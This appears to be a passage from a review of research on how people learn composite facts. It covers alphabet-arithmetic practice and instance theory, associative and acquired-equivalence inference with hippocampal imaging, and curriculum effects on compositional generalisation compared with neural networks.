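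In a 13th session, the same people answered questions about the half of the alphabet they had not practised. They slowed down sharply, and the slope rose to about 400 ms. If practice had made them better at counting in general, they should have been faster on the new letters too. Logan therefore argues that they had stored answers to particular questions.

On other tasks, practice brings some general improvement. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* timed adults with and without learning disorders on sheets of repeated items. Their average time fell from 126 to 54 seconds over the practice sheets, then rose to 102 seconds with new items, so about a third of the gain carried over.

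### Why stored answers take over

Logan's explanation, the instance theory, is that memory stores a separate record each time someone answers "A + 2". When the question comes up again, counting races against the retrieval of every stored record, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Counting doesn't get faster, but the more records there are, the more likely it is that at least one comes back quickly.

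Logan simulated this race with a calculation that took 350 to 450 ms on average and records that each took 400 or 500 ms to retrieve. A single record was usually no faster than the calculation, but after 32 presentations the calculation finished first in only 16% of trials.

The theory predicts that response time falls along a power curve:

time = a + b · N^(−c)

N is the number of times the question has come up, a is the fastest possible response time, b is the most time that practice can save, and c sets how quickly response times fall. For true equations with + 2, Logan's fitted values were a = 384 ms, b = 2,052 ms and c = 0.317. The curve starts at about 2,440 ms, reaches 1,410 ms at the 9th presentation, and falls only to 910 ms by the 72nd. The theory also predicts that the spread of response times shrinks with the same exponent, and the data for + 2, + 3 and + 4 fitted this reasonably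 well.

People can store an answer without first deriving it many times. Logan and Klapp had another group learn six facts by rote, and they reached the same performance in a single session. The speed of learning depended on how often each fact came up, not on how many facts there were. This shows that stored answers can produce a flat slope, but not that they flattened it in the long training.

### Whether people stop counting

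Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, question how flat the slope was. By the end of Logan and Klapp's training, people answered + 5 questions faster than + 4 questions. Several had deliberately memorised the + 5 answers because these were the hardest. Logan, who tried the task as a pilot, remembered E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. These memorised answers lower the average slope, even if people still answered all the other questions by counting.

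Thevenot and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 people and 25 sessions. The table gives the slope in ms per letter for the original experiment and the repeat.

| Experiment | All questions | Without + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, session 12 | 45 | About 125 |
| Repeat, session 1 | 472 | 536 |
| Repeat, session 12 | 163 | 286 |
| Repeat, session 25 | 108 | 217 |

At 217 ms per letter, people would have had time to count. When Thevenot and colleagues added + 6 questions in a second experiment, the sudden drop in response time moved to + 6, as one would expect if people memorise the longest counts first. The researchers conclude that practice mainly makes counting faster and that people recall answers only for some questions.

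The averages also hide large differences between people. Six of the 19 never showed a drop at + 5 and ended with a slope of 265 ms, so they were probably still counting. Another six showed the drop consistently from some session onwards, and three of these later showed one at + 4 as well. The remaining seven had no stable pattern.

The 13th session cannot settle the matter if people get faster only along the stretch of the alphabet they have practised. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) includes this kind of speed-up. Its simulated learner uses counting or recall, whichever it expects to be quicker, and reproduces the finding that people memorise larger problems earlier. It also reproduces an experiment in which people relied more on recall after training on A, C and E than on A, B and C, where counting from one letter practises steps needed for the others. Counting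 and recall coexist at the end of learning.

Psychologists have the same dispute about ordinary addition. Six-year-olds take about 400 ms longer for each unit of the smaller number, while adults take only 20 ms longer. The traditional explanation is that adults recall the answer and fall back on counting in about 5% of cases, which would average out to 20 ms. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argue instead that adults count very quickly without noticing. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still describe the debate as heated.

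### Evidence from brain scans

Yang and Jiang (2025), in *Cost-benefit tradeoff mediates the transition*, used brain imaging to look for the switch from working out an answer to recalling it. They taught 33 people two sequences, A and B, that put the same five tasks in different orders. In the scanner, people had to say which task came at a given position, such as the fourth in sequence A. They could step through the sequence from the beginning or recall the answer directly.

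At first, people were slower for later positions, but this difference shrank over six blocks of questions. A model in which people weigh the effort of stepping against the strength of their direct memory fitted the response times better than one in which they switch to memory once it reaches a fixed strength. People also slowed down briefly just after the model's estimate of when they switched.

The scans are consistent with a change of method. Stepping to A4 and stepping to B4, for example, share three intermediate tasks. Yang and Jiang found that on trials the model classed as stepping, brain activity was more alike when two questions shared more intermediate tasks. They found no such effect on trials it classed as direct recall. People therefore seem to skip the intermediate steps when they recall the answer, although this conclusion depends on the model having sorted the trials correctly.

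### Linking pairs that share a member

In alphabet arithmetic, people train on the composite facts themselves. In studies of associative inference, they instead learn pairs AB and BC, and researchers test whether they can connect A with C, which they have never seen together. *Integrating across memory episodes* describes a typical procedure. In each round, people saw 24 pairs of pictures: eight AB pairs, eight BC pairs that reused the B pictures, and eight unrelated pairs. The researchers then tested whether people could match each A with its C, and afterwards tested them on the pairs they had seen.

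There are two accounts of how people learn composites. On the encoding account, seeing B again brings A to mind, and the learner links A with C immediately. On the retrieval account, the learner keeps AB and BC separate and combines them only when asked about AC. In the terms used for networks, AC is a stored composite on the first account and a derived one on the second.

Much of the imaging evidence concerns the hippocampus, a brain structure crucial for remembering events. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* reports that damage to it typically impairs inference but spares memory for the learned pairs. Knowing both pairs is therefore not enough to connect them. But this doesn't establish when healthy people make the connection, because the hippocampus could be needed either while they learn the pairs or when they make the inference.

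Several findings suggest that people form the link during learning. According to *EPS mid-career prize 2018*, increases in hippocampal activity while people learn the pairs predict how well they later make inferences. *Integrating Events Across Levels of Consciousness* cites Shohamy and Wagner's 2008 study, and work by Zeithamova and Preston, as evidence that people combine memories of separate events into networks that support inference. *Interactions between Memory and New Learning* summarises a later study by Zeithamova and colleagues, in which people whose brains reactivated old memories more strongly during new learning also showed more signs of having connected the old memories with the new ones.

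The order of learning also matters. *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures* found signs of integration in the brain when people learned the AB pairs before the BC pairs, but not when the two were mixed. Its explanation is that a well-established AB memory is more likely to come to mind when B reappears.

Researchers can use response times to test whether people have linked two items, without asking them to make an inference. In *Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation*, Tompary, Davachi and Audrain (2024) showed people sequences of objects, some of which had an object in common. In a later recognition task, seeing one object affected how quickly people responded to another from an overlapping sequence, even though the two had never appeared together. This happened only for sequences learned 24 hours earlier,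 which suggests that the link forms gradually in memory after learning. However, rapid, unprompted recall of the shared object could produce a similar effect.

There is also evidence that people work out the connection when asked, since hippocampal activity increases when they successfully retrieve inferred links. Both accounts may be right. *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations* gives the example of meeting a colleague's daughter in the park with an unfamiliar woman. One memory may connect the woman with the colleague, while another preserves the meeting itself.

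### Acquired equivalence

A related task tests acquired equivalence, a looser kind of inference in which people who have learned that two things share one association expect them to share others. For example, if two friends, Kyle and Brad, are both from New York, and Kyle is spending the summer at the Jersey Shore, people may guess that Brad will go there too. Unlike the birthplace of Ana's mother, Brad's holiday does not follow from the known facts, so the guess can be wrong.

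Berens and Bird (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in generalizing configural relationships*, scanned people during learning and testing. Those with more hippocampal activity during the test generalised better, which suggests that they worked out some answers on the spot. Activity in the same region at the end of learning, before they needed to generalise, also predicted their scores. Both results are correlations between people, so they show that the hippocampus is involved at both stages but not how much each stage contributes to a given answer.

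People can also have trouble telling inferred facts from learned ones. *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* raises the possibility that someone remembers two friends mentioning the Jersey Shore when only one did. Learning and generalising can fail separately. *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood* describes a comparison in which people with Parkinson's disease had trouble learning the pairs, while people with a shrunken hippocampus had trouble generalising from them.

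### Combining newly learned operations

Even young children can apply two new operations in succession. Piantadosi and Aslin (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, tested children aged three and a half to four and a half on a toy car that changed when it passed behind a screen. The children had to predict how the car would look after two changes. They chose correctly more often than chance without explicit training on the combination. Dautriche and Chemla (2025), in *Evidence for compositional abilities in one-year-old infants*, argue that composing doesn't need advanced language, because it often amounts to applying one function to the result of another.

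How well adults learn a composite rule depends on the order in which they learn its parts. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people inferred a rule that multiplied a quantity by the number of stripes on an object and then subtracted the number of spots. Those who learned the simpler part first gave the expected answer to 44.7% of new cases, compared with 22.6% for those who learned the parts in the reverse order. Results varied widely within both groups, and the researchers note that no answer was strictly wrong, because the examples were compatible with more than one rule.

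Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) tested the effect of order in more detail in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*. People learned to drag a pirate to the right place in a circular arena for each of 25 coloured shapes. In the grid version, the colour gave one coordinate and the shape the other. In the polar version, one gave the distance from the centre and the other the angle. People practised nine of the shapes with feedback, then placed the pirate for the other 16 without it.

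Dekker and colleagues' first experiment varied which nine shapes people practised. In aligned training, only colour or only shape changed at a time, while in misaligned training both changed together. The second experiment always used aligned examples, presented either in blocks, one feature at a time, or in random order. The researchers counted someone as generalising if the correct positions explained their answers to the 16 unpractised shapes better than random placement did, and excluded people who had not learned the practised shapes well enough. The table also shows standard neural networks trained on the same schedules.

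| Training | People who generalised | Networks that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, aligned | About 74% | 0% |
| Grid, misaligned | 34% | 39% |
| Polar, aligned | 84% | 0% |
| Polar, misaligned | 70% | 0% |
| Grid, in blocks | 81% | 2% |
| Grid, random order | 60% | 0% |
| Polar, in blocks | 92% | 21% |
| Polar, random order | 80% | 23% |

People did better when training let them concentrate on one feature at a time, though the differences in the counts were just short of statistical significance for the polar versions. On the grid with misaligned training, networks did better than people on both the counts and the average scores, although Dekker and colleagues write that people outperformed networks in every condition of the first experiment.

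### What the comparison with networks can show

Dekker and colleagues then modified the networks to see what would make them respond to training order as people do. They added a second set of connections, which strengthened when an input and an output changed together and switched the ordinary connections on or off. When only colour changes and the pirate's position shifts sideways, the network can learn that colour controls sideways movement and block its influence on the other direction. Like people, the modified networks did better with aligned than with misaligned training, and better with blocks than with random order. Their average score on the aligned grid was still well below the human average.

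*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers another explanation of the same human results. In-context learning means working from examples in the input with the parameters fixed, and in-weight learning means changing the parameters. On this account, in-context learning explains why people compose and why grouping examples into blocks helps, while in-weight learning explains why mixing examples helps on tasks without a simple rule. Similar behaviour does not establish that people use the same mechanism, and this also applies to Lake and Baroni's network, which scored about as well as people on invented languages.

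People also brought knowledge to the task that the networks lacked. Before training, Dekker and colleagues had 476 people arrange the coloured shapes by similarity, and 266 of them made a grid. Those 266 later generalised better than the others on the grid task, though training order still affected them. Some of the gap between people and standard networks may therefore reflect people's earlier experience with rows and columns.

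The pirate task also does not require chaining facts. Colour and shape each determine part of the answer independently, so the task can show whether a learner separates two features and recombines them, but not whether the learner can recall one fact and use it to find the next.
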